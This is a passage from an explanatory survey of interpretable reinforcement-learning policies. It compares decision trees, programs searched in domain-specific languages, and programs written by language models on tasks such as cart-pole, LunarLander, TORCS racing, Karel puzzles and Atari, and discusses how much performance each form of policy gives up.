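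The choice of tree method often mattered more than the choice between a tree and a network. In the 3D grid, VIPER's tree scored zero because the network it copied scored zero, while DTPO's tree scored 49.3. On the 12×12 lake, DTPO's tree scored 0.15 and VIPER's scored 0.62. An engineer who tried only one method could have wrongly concluded that trees can't do one of these tasks.

Marton and colleagues ran a similar comparison with five training runs per method. They produced their copied trees with a simplified version of VIPER, which they found performed about as well as the original at these sizes.

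| Task | Network | SYMPOL | Copy, up to 32 leaves | Copy, up to 256 leaves | Soft tree | Soft tree, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 | 128 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −97 | −75 | −77 | −205 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 95 | 94 | 97 | 96 | −4 | −10 |
| Pendulum, continuous | −191 | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −310 | −1,343 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −57 | −197 | −150 | −124 | −221 |

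SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average, counting both questions and leaves. They nearly matched the network in three of the tasks, fell short in Pendulum and failed in LunarLander. In five small grid worlds with doors, keys and lava, SYMPOL scored at most 0.012 below the network on a scale with a maximum near 1, and in one it scored 0.95 to the network's 0.76. Marton and colleagues think that trees suit such worlds because a question about one input ("is there lava ahead?") captures what matters, while motion depends on several quantities together.

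A small tree can do far better in Pendulum than the copied trees did. In Vos and Verwer's version, the controller could only push at full force in one direction or the other, and a VIPER tree with at most 16 leaves averaged −207. The continuous version also allows both of those pushes, so the same tree could be used there. Most of the loss from −191 to −1,251 must therefore be search gap. It is less clear how much of the loss in LunarLander is search gap. Ringer and Tokic's copied tree averaged 233 there, so some tree can land the spacecraft, though perhaps not one with 50 nodes.

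### Learning which questions to ask

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to train trees with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm by making the tree's tests part of the task. In the four-cell grid, the agent can still move in four directions, but its policy now receives only upper and lower bounds on its position, which at first cover the whole grid. An extra action tests whether the agent is in the left column, and the result tightens the bounds. After each move, the bounds reset to the whole grid. Any fixed rule that chooses actions from the bounds alone is a decision tree, with the tests as its splits and the moves as its leaves.

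Vos and Verwer left this method out of their comparison because, they said, it needs a full description of the task. Kohler and colleagues call this a misunderstanding and say they are the first to benchmark the method properly since Topin's team introduced it.

They chose the four-cell grid because they could work out the best tree by hand. In their version, each question takes up a time step, so the best policy would ask none without a reward for asking. They therefore gave the agent a bonus of between 0 and 1 per question. At a bonus of 0.5, the one-split tree is worth 73.9, and a larger tree that sometimes asks a second question is worth 73.6. Always going right is worth 49.75, and asking questions forever is worth 50.

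The learning algorithms rarely found the one-split tree. Kohler and colleagues tried six of them at 100 different bonuses, with 100 runs each, and the most common result was a tree with no split. They then fixed the bonus at 0.5 and tried a wide range of settings, training each run for a million steps. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, found the one-split tree in 3% of runs. When the policy could use the agent's true position, Q-learning found the best policy in 50% of runs, whether or not the task included the extra question actions. Both rates average over good and bad settings, so a well-tuned learner might beat either.

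Kohler and colleagues attribute it to partial observability. Before the first question, the bounds are the same in all four cells, and the policy has no memory of earlier moves that might tell them apart, so it has to take the same action in all four. In an ordinary Markov decision process, at least one policy is best from every state, and Q-learning relies on this. Here there may be no such policy. Going straight down would be quickest from the top right cell, but the best tree starts with its question there too, because the bounds don't distinguish that cell from the others.

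The value of each question also depends on the rest of the policy, which affects how often the agent is in each cell when it asks, so changing one part of the policy changes the values elsewhere. Sometimes the best rule without memory is to toss a coin between going right and going down, which always reaches the goal eventually but isn't an ordinary tree. Finding the best memoryless rule without randomness is NP-hard in general, even with a complete description of the task, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

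Kohler and colleagues tested this diagnosis on a task in which the agent sorts four data points into two classes and its actions don't affect what comes next. The partial view does no harm in such a task, and the algorithms consistently found the best tree. If the diagnosis is right, the difficulty should arise in sequential tasks but not in one-step decisions such as granting a loan.

Kohler and colleagues also repeated one of Topin and colleagues' experiments, in which trees with at most two questions per decision balance a pole for up to 200 steps. The original paper had found direct training and copying about equally good. In the new runs, the best version of direct training averaged 139 steps, and the trees it produced most often just repeated one action and lasted about ten steps. Its best tree reached 175. Copied trees were far more consistent, with a typical score of 185 and a best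 of 200. This isn't an exact replication, because the original paper doesn't say how it limited the depth of its trees and Kohler and colleagues had to try several ways.

They advise giving up on this line of research and either copying networks or training parametric trees, whose shape the engineer fixes beforehand. They count SYMPOL and DTPO as parametric, although DTPO fixes only the maximum size and regrows the tree each round. The advice seems sound for anyone who needs a tree today. But the experiments test only one way of training trees. A tree with a single question is optimal for the grid, so the 97% of runs that missed it can't be evidence that trees are poorly suited to the task.

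### How much a small tree can hold

Methods that search for the best tree of a given size provide better evidence about this form of policy. Using the solver from their 2023 study, Vos and Verwer found that trees with seven questions in total came close to the unrestricted optimum in 8 of their 13 small tasks.

Better solvers keep reducing the measured performance loss. *SPOT* alternates between working out the value of each state under the current tree and searching for the tree that would do best given those values. In one test, it used a model of the FireWire connection protocol with 4,093 states and a limit of three questions per decision. Vos and Verwer's solver reached a normalised return of 0.05 in an hour. SPOT did no better from a random start, but it reached 0.64 when it started from a tree that the older solver had found in five minutes. This reduced the measured loss from 0.95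 to 0.36, and nobody has shown that it can't fall further.

Some of the loss seems to come from the size limit. In their 2024 paper, Vos and Verwer varied the number of leaves and took the best of six runs at each size. Trees needed four leaves for a nearly perfect score in cart-pole, eight in the 4×4 Frozen Lake and 16 in Pendulum. The harder cart-pole, in which the policy first has to swing the pole up, needed between 64 and 128. This task has the 26% loss in the table of 16-leaf trees, so much of that loss is probably representation gap. A tree large enough to remove that gap would be hard to read. Vos and Verwer say that a tree they trained for this task with a limit of 32 leaves may already be too large to interpret exactly, though a reader can still make sense of its parts.

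### Weighted sums in the questions or the leaves

Ordinary trees have trouble with decisions that depend on how two quantities compare. Suppose a ventilation system should open a window whenever the air outside is cooler than the air inside, and both temperatures are equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range. An ordinary tree tests one temperature at a time, so it can only use a staircase to approximate the diagonal line where the two are equal. With one test, it is wrong 25% of the time. If it divides the range of one temperature into n equal strips and gives each strip its own threshold for the other, it needs 2n − 1 tests and is wrong in 1/(4n) of cases, which is 5% with nine tests and 1% with 49.

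An oblique tree, whose questions can combine weighted inputs, needs only one question to check whether the inside temperature minus the outside temperature is above zero. The programmatic trees in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* allow such questions. The temperature question is as easy to read as an ordinary one because both inputs are temperatures and the weights are 1 and −1. A question that adds 0.7 times a position, −2.3 times a speed and 0.4 times an angle is much harder to put into words.

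Decision trees that test a weighted sum of several inputs at each node do not always score better than trees that test one input at a time. In Marton and colleagues' comparison, soft trees, which use weighted sums, did worse than SYMPOL's plain trees in LunarLander and failed in Mountain Car.

The other option is to keep the questions simple and put a formula in each leaf. In an ordinary tree, a leaf for a continuous control task holds one fixed number, such as a push of 0.8. A linear leaf holds a weighted sum of the inputs, so the push can shrink smoothly as a pole approaches the upright position. Bastani and colleagues tried this in cart-pole. Their ordinary tree earned a perfect return of 200, but it only kept the pole from falling and didn't settle it upright. They also trained a tree with one question and two linear leaves to copy a controller from classical engineering. This tree earned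 the same return and provably settled the pole if the pole started close to upright. Comparing returns, the usual way to measure performance cost, would not have shown the improvement.

Hellouin de Menibus's thesis tests trees with linear leaves on a harder task, the continuous version of LunarLander. It builds on an earlier design, interpretable continuous control trees, which uses hard questions to choose actions during training and limits how many inputs each leaf may use. The thesis adds a switch to every question so that training can turn off questions that don't help. The resulting trees averaged between 130 and 285, depending on the set-up, and a network averaged 287, so the best set-up performed almost as well as the network. SYMPOL's trees with fixed actions in the leaves scored −57 in the version of LunarLander with discrete controls.

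Some of the thesis's trees have only one to three leaves. A tree with one leaf has no splits and is just a formula, so its behavior is as hard to picture as that of the three sums that control the car in Mountain Car.

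## Programs found by searching a restricted language

A decision tree selects an action based on the current state. A program can also compare a sensor reading with the previous one, keep a running total, or repeat a step until something changes. An ordinary programming language allows far too many programs to search, and very few of them could control a car. Researchers therefore search within a domain-specific language, a small language made for one kind of task. Its designer chooses which sensors a program can read, which actions it can take and how it can combine them, and in doing so decides in advance what counts as readable.

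### A language for driving

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, designed such a language for TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The car has 29 sensors, and the policy sets the accelerator and the steering. The team already expected that a PID controller, a standard formula from control engineering, would drive reasonably well. The formula compares a sensor reading with a target and calls the difference the error. These are the rules of the language, in plainer notation:

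```
program    = controller, or: if condition then program else program
controller = c1 · (error now)
           + c2 · (sum of the last five errors)
           + c3 · (previous reading − reading now)
condition  = a weighted sum of readings is above 0 (may be joined by "and", "or")
```

The search chooses the sensors, the conditions and all the constants. It found this program for the accelerator on a track called Aalborg:

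```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line: target = 0.44
else:                                          target = 0.40

accelerator = 3.97 · (target − revs)
            + 0.01 · (sum of the last five values of target − revs)
            + 48.79 · (previous revs − revs)
```

Here "revs" is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. If the engine has been running steadily at 0.42, the program's output is 0.08 on the centre line and −0.08 elsewhere. If the revs have just risen from 0.41 to 0.42, the last term alone contributes −0.49, which stops the engine from surging. A reader can work out these values with a calculator and ignore the other 27 sensors. A reader might also notice that the car's position runs from −1 to 1, so the band around the centre line is narrow and the first branch will rarely apply.

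### Imitating a neural driver

Scoring each candidate program by its reward works badly, because a small change to a program can change its reward erratically. The method in the 2018 paper, neurally directed program search (NDPS), uses a network as a guide:

1. Train a network to drive. Let it complete a lap, and record the sensor readings and its actions.
2. Build a pool of programs that imitate the record, race them, and start from the one with the highest reward.
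3. Let the current program drive a lap. Label the readings it encounters with the network's actions, as DAgger does, and add them to the record.
4. List programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first, and tune the constants of each to bring its outputs close to the network's.
5. Switch to the closest match, and repeat from step 3 until the reward stops improving.

The resulting program took 1:01.56 per lap on a speedway, 13% longer than the network's 54.27 seconds. On Aalborg, the harder track, it took 2:38.87, 45% longer than the network's 1:49.66. Measured by the training reward, averaged per time step, the losses are only 3% and 23%, so the size of the loss depends on whether the owner cares about lap times or reward.

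The team also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the network as a guide, the search found a program that took 2:07 on the speedway, but in the 12 hours allowed it found none that could finish on Aalborg. Without step 3, or without the PID template, no program finished on either track. Banning "if" statements made almost no difference on the speedway (1:01.60) and added six seconds on Aalborg. Most of the driving skill therefore came from the PID formula, which the designers had supplied.

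The program's laps were slower, but it was much more robust. When the two sensors that the program depends on were randomly blocked half of the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on the speedway before crashing, while the network drove 21 metres. The program also finished four unfamiliar tracks on which the network crashed.

Some of the loss was probably search gap. On Mountain Car, Verma and colleagues tuned the programs' constants in two ways. Their usual method, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next values, produced a program that averaged −144. A constraint solver produced one that averaged −108. The network averaged −85 and random play −200, so the loss was 0.51 of the network's advantage over random play with the usual method and 0.20 with the solver. The solver couldn't handle continuous controls, so the team had to tune the racing programs with the usual method.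 But they think that method did badly on Mountain Car because the task has only three possible actions, a handicap that would not apply to racing.

### Keeping the teacher close to the program

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to narrow the imitation gap by changing the teacher. In their method, PROPEL, the teacher is the current program plus a small neural correction:

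h(s) = π(s) + λ·f(s)

where π is the program, f a network and λ a small constant. Each round trains f on the task's rewards while π stays fixed, then fits a new program to imitate h. Because λ is small, the teacher never drives very differently from the last program.

The team ran each method 25 times per track and reported the median of the best lap times, in seconds.

| Track | Network | NDPS program | PROPEL program | PROPEL tree |
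|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 79 | 108 | 94 | 78 |
| E-Road | 90 | 127 | 119 | 79 |
| Aalborg | 101 | 163 | 147 | 110 |
| Ruudskogen | crashed | crashed | 125 | 119 |
| Alpine-2 | crashed | crashed | 257 | 236 |

PROPEL reduced the programs' slowdown from 37% to 19% on G-Track, from 41% to 33% on E-Road and from 62% to 46% on Aalborg. Its language was much the same as that of NDPS, so at least that much of the NDPS loss came from the search failing to find better programs that the language allowed. PROPEL's trees were faster still on every track, though a tree is readable only if it is small. Their speed suggests that the PID language limited how fast the programs could be.

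PROPEL succeeded on the two hardest tracks partly because it started from a hand-written controller. That controller never crashed but took 313 seconds to get around G-Track. When PROPEL started from a neural driver instead, it failed on several tracks.

They also tested every driver on the four tracks it hadn't trained on, which gives 20 pairings of training track and test track. The median program finished in ten of these and the median network in two. But eight of the 20 pairings involve networks trained on Ruudskogen or Alpine-2, where most networks had never learned to complete a lap. In the other 12, the median program finished in five and the median network in two. Where both finished, the network was faster, in one case taking 91 seconds to the program's 201.

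### Searching a learned space of programs

Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, did without a teacher. They worked on the Karel grid puzzles, in a language with five actions, five yes-or-no sensors, conditions and loops. In this language, a staircase of any height needs only one loop:

```
while there is no marker here:
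    turn left, move, turn right, move
```

Changing one word can ruin such a program, while two programs that look quite different may do exactly the same thing. LEAPS, the team's method, therefore first arranges programs by what they do:

1. Generate 50,000 random programs without reference to any puzzle.
2. Train one network to turn a program into a list of numbers and another to turn the numbers back into a program. Reward them for giving similar numbers to programs that behave alike.
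3. For a given puzzle, sample some lists of numbers, decode them into programs and run the programs.
4. Sample again near the lists that scored best, and repeat.

LEAPS matched or beat every network in five of six puzzles. In the sixth, Harvester, the agent has to pick up a marker from every cell. LEAPS scored 0.45 out of 1 on it, and the best network scored 0.90. Trivedi and colleagues had written a program by hand that solves Harvester. If that program scores 1, the representation gap is −0.10 and the search gap is 0.55. The hand-written program is longer and more complex than most of the random programs LEAPS learned from. With three edits, people with a basic understanding of programming raised the average reward of LEAPS's weaker programs by 97%.

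In *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024) found that searching the programs directly, with no training beforehand, did significantly better than LEAPS and a successor, which search a learned space. Searches in the learned space were more likely to get stuck at a program that no small change could improve. More recently, *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) presents a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that writes grid-world programs about as good as a leading method's while using much less experience.

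### New tracks and larger grids

Rajabpour and colleagues, who put the programs' success on new tracks down to slow driving, trained their more cautious networks by lowering β from 1 to 0.5 in this reward for each step:

β · (speed along the track) − (speed across the track) − (speed × distance from the centre line)

The table compares these cautious networks with the 2018 results. Its last column covers only the networks that learned to complete their training track (13 of 30 on the speedway and 4 of 15 on Aalborg).

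| Track | NDPS program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedway (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13 finished) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

After training on Aalborg, the cautious networks were faster than the program on all three tracks and just as safe. PROPEL's trees also fit the explanation that low speed helps with new tracks, since they were faster than its programs and coped less well with new tracks. In the speedway results, the cautious networks were slower than the program, but three or four of the 13 still crashed on each new track. Low speed can't be the whole explanation there, although the program's record rests on only three runs.

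Only about a third of the networks trained on the speedway, and about a quarter of those trained on Aalborg, could finish a given new track. NDPS has the same problem, because it needs a neural driver to imitate. In the 2019 comparison, its programs crashed in the same share of runs as the networks they copied, from 24% on G-Track to 92% on Alpine-2.

If a driver has to handle unfamiliar tracks, the program should be compared with the cautious networks rather than the network that does 1:49 on Aalborg but crashes elsewhere. Compared with the cautious networks, the program is 10% slower on Aalborg instead of 45%, and it takes about a fifth less time on the speedway.

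In Karel, the networks' inputs were the problem. The table gives the average score on the small training grids, followed by the score on 100×100 grids.

| Puzzle | LEAPS program | Network, whole grid | Network with memory, local view | Simple network, local view and last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
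| Adding markers (TopOff) | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Four corners | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

An agent that senses only the neighbouring cells can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. But such an agent can receive the same readings going up a staircase as going down. Adding its last action to the simple network's input was enough to fix this. A larger grid changes the size of the whole-grid network's input, so Trivedi and colleagues had to retrain that network from scratch. Its zeros, at least for the staircase and the maze, therefore show that it failed to learn on a large grid, rather than that it failed to transfer what it had learned on a small one. LEAPS's programs didn't always transfer, as the drop from 0.81 to 0.21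 shows.

These results leave little evidence from TORCS or Karel that programs generalise better because they are programs. A weaker claim still holds, that a restricted language forces its designer to choose a few relevant inputs before training, whereas the people who trained the networks had to discover later that fewer inputs would help. The parking exercise is also weak evidence for better generalisation. On spaces like those in training, networks succeeded 86% of the time and programs 26%. In tighter spaces both fell below 20%, with a much smaller drop for the programs because their success rate was already low.

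Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to generalise better on some tasks, and propose testing them on problems that are hard for networks to learn for a known reason. Their example is a maze with wide corridors and few walls, where the agent has to find the shortest route. Following a wall no longer works, so the agent has to remember where it has been. A program can do this with a queue, a list from which it takes the oldest entry first, but networks have trouble learning to use one. In a trial, a language model wrote a Python program that scored 1.00 on both 20×20 and 100×100 mazes, while networks with memory scored 0.09 and 0.11.

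The trial has the same flaw that its authors found in earlier work. The Python program reads the positions of all the walls and the goal, although they describe a task in which the agent can sense only the cells around it. A fair comparison would give both policies the same inputs.

### Training a program on rewards

Training a program to imitate a network can itself reduce performance. *Learning Programmatic Policies from ReLU Neural Networks* (Orfanos, 2023) compared programs trained this way with programs trained directly on rewards, using the same language and size limit for both. Direct training did better on all eight control tasks, although on several the margin was tiny. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, direct training scored 10,773 and imitation scored 3,569, so the search gap accounted for at least 7,200 points of the imitating program's loss.

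The direct method, π-PRL, trains a soft program, much like a soft tree. During training, each point in the program has one probability of ending there and another of adding a further condition. At the end, the method keeps only the most probable program, which can greatly reduce performance. In one maze for a four-legged robot, the soft program scored 363 and the program extracted from it scored −506. More training raised the extracted program's score only to −224.

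Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, make the program settle on one structure while it is still training. They penalise the entropy

H = −Σ p_d · log p_d

where p_d is the probability that the program ends after d levels. If two lengths are equally likely, H is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99%, H is 0.06. Hu and colleagues prove that the share of probability lost in the final step is at most H, so a low entropy means there is little left to discard. The penalty adjusts itself during training, since one that is too strong at the start would fix the structure before the method had explored the alternatives.

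This DiPRL program gets a perfect score in cart-pole:

```
if −0.16 − 0.31·position − 2.1·speed − 6.6·angle − 2.3·turning speed > 0: push left
else:                                                                     push right
```

It is a weighted sum of four inputs, but its four weights have the same sign, so a reader can put the rule into words: push towards the side where the pole is leaning or falling. Across five tasks, with three runs each, the average returns were:

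| Task | Network | DiPRL program | π-PRL program | Copied tree (VIPER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −63 | −80 | −89 | −68 |
| Mountain Car | −99 | −111 | −172 | −97 |
| DoorKey (a grid world) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| LunarLander | 283 | 260 | 257 | 164 |

DiPRL's performance loss is zero in cart-pole and 0.12 in Mountain Car, again assuming that random play scores −200 in Mountain Car. In LunarLander, its raw return is 8% lower than the network's. Copied trees did better than DiPRL in Acrobot and Mountain Car but far worse in DoorKey and LunarLander.

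DiPRL beat the network on some harder tasks. In the robot maze, it scored 220 and the network scored −657. But the network's training method was already known to struggle on these tasks, so these results are weak evidence of how much performance is lost by requiring readability. DiPRL also scored well below the soft program, which reached 363. The language has no loops. Hu and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people understand the programs.

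A restricted language doesn't guarantee that programs will be readable. Orfanos shows that a network whose hidden units output the larger of zero and a weighted sum, like the small heating network, can be rewritten exactly as an if-else program. Each unit is either zero or positive, so n units give at most 2ⁿ branches. The heating network becomes four branches with one formula each, which is quite readable. A network with 32 units could need more than four billion branches. After Orfanos removed the branches that were never used, roughly 240 to 6,200 remained, depending on the task.

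### Scheduling a factory

The same team has also tried programs on job-shop scheduling, an industrial problem. Each job is a series of operations, each operation needs a particular machine, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. Factories often use simple rules, such as doing the shortest operation first. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) search for programs that switch between five such rules. Each condition for switching is a weighted sum of five quantities, such as the share of machines that are free. Their method, ProRL, needs no neural teacher. It makes random changes to a program's structure, tunes the constants of each variant, and keeps the best.

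Hu and colleagues measured how much longer each schedule was than the best one known, on 16 sets of standard problems. The fairest comparison is with a network that chooses among the same five rules, and ProRL beat it on every set. With 15 jobs and 15 machines, ProRL's schedules were 9.1% longer than the best known and the network's were 17.0% longer. With 100 jobs and 20 machines, the figures were 1.0% and 7.1%. They attribute the difference to the reward, which is given only when the whole schedule is finished. This makes it hard to determine which of the network's choices helped, while ProRL compares only complete schedules.

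The best of the neural schedulers that build or improve a schedule directly, without using the five rules, beat ProRL on 13 of the 16 sets, by 0.1 to 3.1 percentage points. Some of that gap presumably comes from the five rules, which limit the schedules a program can produce however well it switches between the rules.

ProRL trains a new program for each scheduling problem, which takes about 22 minutes. A manager who wants to check the policy therefore has to read a new program each time. A factory could instead use a conventional solver, which has no learned policy. Given an hour per problem, the solver produced better schedules than ProRL on every set except the one with 100 jobs.

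## Programs written by language models

Language models let researchers search for policies in ordinary Python instead of a small, purpose-built language. The models learn from large amounts of existing code, so the changes they propose usually run.

Python can express any neural network, so if program length doesn't matter, the representation gap can't be above zero, and any performance a Python policy loses relative to the network is due to the search gap. But a network written out in Python is no easier to read than the original, so a Python policy is auditable only if it is short and clear.

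### Write, run, read, revise

The search is a loop:

1. An engineer tells a language model the rules of the task, the inputs the policy will receive and the actions it can take. The model writes a policy as code.
2. A computer runs the policy and records its score, any error messages and what happened before each failure.
3. The model receives the program together with this record and writes a new version.
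4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the budget runs out, and the engineer keeps the best version.

The finished policy runs without the language model.

The loop helps with the search gap because a failed program produces a record of how it failed as well as a low score. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the video game Pong. An early program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and stopped within 8 pixels of it. It lost by 8 points, and the record showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late. The model then rewrote the program to aim for the height the ball would reach five time steps later, and reduced the margin to 4 pixels. The new version won its first game by 18 points, out of a possible 21. A search that makes random edits would have had to discover by chance that using the ball's speed helps.

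*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of the loop on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, with about 45 requests to the language model in each. Two versions relied mainly on earlier programs and their scores, and their best policies had average scores of 9 and 6. The third also described how the landings had failed and included hints about the task, and its best policy averaged 67. Because the third version added both, the experiment can't show how much the failure descriptions contributed.

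Revisions often make a program worse. In Ahmed and colleagues' Atari experiments, 72% of the games had scores below that of the best program found so far in the same run, and 28% of scores were more than a quarter lower than the previous score. Every revised program ran without crashing, so the lower scores came from bad strategy rather than broken code.

### Sixteen text games

Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the loop on 16 one-player text games in *AutoHarness* (2026). A small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the programs. The search kept a tree of versions and divided its effort between improving the best ones and exploring the others. A program that made an illegal move scored 0. Any other program scored 0.5 + 0.5r, where r is the game's final reward between 0 and 1, so legal play alone earned half the maximum score. The search averaged 89 rounds per game.

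The finished programs averaged a reward of 0.870. GPT-5.2-High, a much larger language model that chose every move itself, averaged 0.844. The two tied in eight games, and these were the others:

| Game | Program | GPT-5.2-High |
|---|---|---|
| Peg solitaire | 1.000 | 0.429 |
| Fifteen puzzle | 0.597 | 0.183 |
| 2048 | 0.912 | 0.745 |
| Choosing between slot machines | 0.459 | 1.000 |
| Blackjack | 0.410 | 0.480 |
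| Minesweeper | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| Secretary problem (when to stop looking) | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Sokoban | 0.850 | 0.867 |

The programs won three games and lost five. Their lead in the average depends on peg solitaire, where more than a fifth of GPT-5.2-High's moves were illegal. Without that game, the language model averages 0.872 and the programs average 0.861. Because of the cost, Lou and colleagues ran GPT-5.2-High only five times per game, but they ran the programs 20 times.

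These figures don't measure the performance lost by requiring readable policies, because the programs were compared with general language models rather than networks trained on each game. OpenAI has since released several stronger models. The choice of games also favors code, since puzzles such as Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi have textbook solutions that a program can carry out exactly. Lou and colleagues left two-player games out of this test because writing a whole policy for them is much harder. A good player has to reason about the opponent and often search through possible moves during play.

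### Breakout, two robots and 57 Atari games

In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write programs. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and read the results. Weng allowed any code except a trained neural network.

In Breakout, the first working program predicted where the ball would land and scored 99. A later version scored 387 but then kept returning the ball along the same path without hitting another brick. The agent examined a recording and added a rule to aim slightly off-centre after a long time without points, which raised the score to 507. A better way of chasing fast, low balls raised it to 839. The agent then found that the off-centre rule was pulling the paddle away from the last few bricks. It relaxed the rule as the ball approached and added a small correction for the paddle's drift, which brought the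 score to 864, the maximum.

The program had an advantage because it took the positions of the ball and paddle from the game's memory. The agent later replaced this with code that finds them in the screen image, and the program reached 864 again after 14,504 more steps of play. Weng cautions that this step count covers only the change of inputs, since the agent had already worked out the strategy.

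Ant is a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. A program that swings the legs in rhythm scored 2,292, and tuning raised this to 3,162. The agent then added planning. At each step, the program uses a copy of the simulator to test dozens of small adjustments to the next few movements, then makes the first movement of the best plan. With planning, Ant averaged 6,006 over five episodes, which Weng places in the range of common results for neural networks.

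One version compared 48 plans of eight steps each, or 384 simulated steps for every real one. The log's total of 106,300 steps can't include these, since a single 1,000-step episode would need 384,000. This version is therefore not directly comparable to a network that acts without planning. It also relies on an accurate simulator, which the owner of a real robot may not have.

The program for HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, also used the simulator to plan and averaged 11,836.7. Orfanos's directly trained program reached 10,773 without planning, so planning may not have been essential, although the versions of the task may differ.

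Weng also ran the agent on 57 Atari games without supervision, three times with screen images and three times with game memory. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, the median score with images was 0.32 after a million steps of play and 0.81 after 9.7 million. With game memory, the medians were 0.26 and 0.59. Two versions of PPO, a standard method of training networks on rewards, were well behind at a million steps but had medians of 0.88 and 0.92 at ten million. Because random play scores 0, the programs that used images had a performance cost of roughly 0.08 or 0.12 at about ten million steps, depending on the version of PPO. This comparison leaves out the computing power that the language model used.

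Results differed greatly between games, which the median does not show. The programs did relatively well in Tennis, Bowling and Asterix, while PPO was far ahead in Atlantis, Video Pinball and Road Runner. Counting only the best single run for each game would raise the programs' median to 1.18.

### Equal and larger training budgets

Ahmed and colleagues compared programs with PPO on six Atari games. Most of the programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps of play. After 100,000 steps, PPO scored lower than the programs in all six games. After 20 million steps, it scored higher in Pong, Breakout and Freeway but still lower in Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. In at least half of these games, whether using code lowers performance therefore depends on how much training the network gets.

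The experiment helps the programs in two ways. Other software had already interpreted the screen and gave them a list of objects with positions and speeds. Their reported score is also from the best game in each run, which may be higher than the program's average.

For robots, Ahmed and colleagues had the language model define 14 quantities that might matter, such as body tilt or forward speed, and used a numerical search to find how strongly each should affect each motor. HalfCheetah has six motors, so its policy has 84 fitted weights. It scored 3,959, far above two methods that plan with a model of the world written in code, but the experiment did not include a PPO network for comparison. The return could also be misleading, as when the program for a humanoid robot earned 473, mostly from a bonus for staying upright, although the robot typically ended up 44 cm behind its starting point.

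LunarLander allows a direct calculation of the performance cost. After about a million steps of play each, Guo and colleagues' best program averaged 143.6, a PPO network averaged 214 and random play averaged −200. The cost is

(214 − 143.6) / (214 + 200) = 0.17

It would be about 0.29 against the network in the DiPRL experiments, which averaged 283. Most of this loss must be search gap, because DiPRL's own program averaged 260 and anyone could rewrite it in Python. Guo and colleagues emphasise that their program landed successfully in 70% of episodes and the network in only 60%. They scored each program on ten episodes, and if these rates also come from ten episodes each, the difference is one landing.

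Hu, Xialiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, also give the language model images of each policy's behavior. They report performance comparable to PPO's on two standard control tasks.

### Playing with and against others

In games against an opponent, the best policy depends on what the opponent does. A common approach is to keep a growing pool of policies. In each round, a solver computes the best mixture of the policies in the pool, and a training method searches for a new policy that beats this mixture and adds it to the pool. The new policy is usually a neural network. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the training method with a language model that reads the opponents' code, or a summary of it, and writes a program to beat them.

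The test used a small poker game with six cards, played in matches of 100 hands. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that runs many revision loops in parallel, produced the best programs. The table shows average winnings per match.

| Player | Against a near-optimal player | Against one who always calls | Against one who folds whenever possible | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 | 49.3 |
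| Neural networks | −58.4 | 57.7 | 40.7 | 13.3 |
| Near-optimal player | 0.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 39.8 |

The programs did better than the networks against every opponent. They lost only slightly to the near-optimal player, a stronger benchmark whose strategy was computed in advance for a single hand. Their average was higher because they learned to exploit the opponent who always calls.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors, played over 1,000 rounds against 43 programs from past competitions. Policies that the language model had revised in a simple loop won by 160 points on average, while the networks lost by 109. The networks were worse than random play, which breaks even against any opponent. The formula for the performance cost therefore divides by a negative number, and its result is meaningless. A language model that chose every throw itself won by 193, but it lost by more against its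 worst opponent than the revised policies did against theirs, and it needed 1,000 calls per match.

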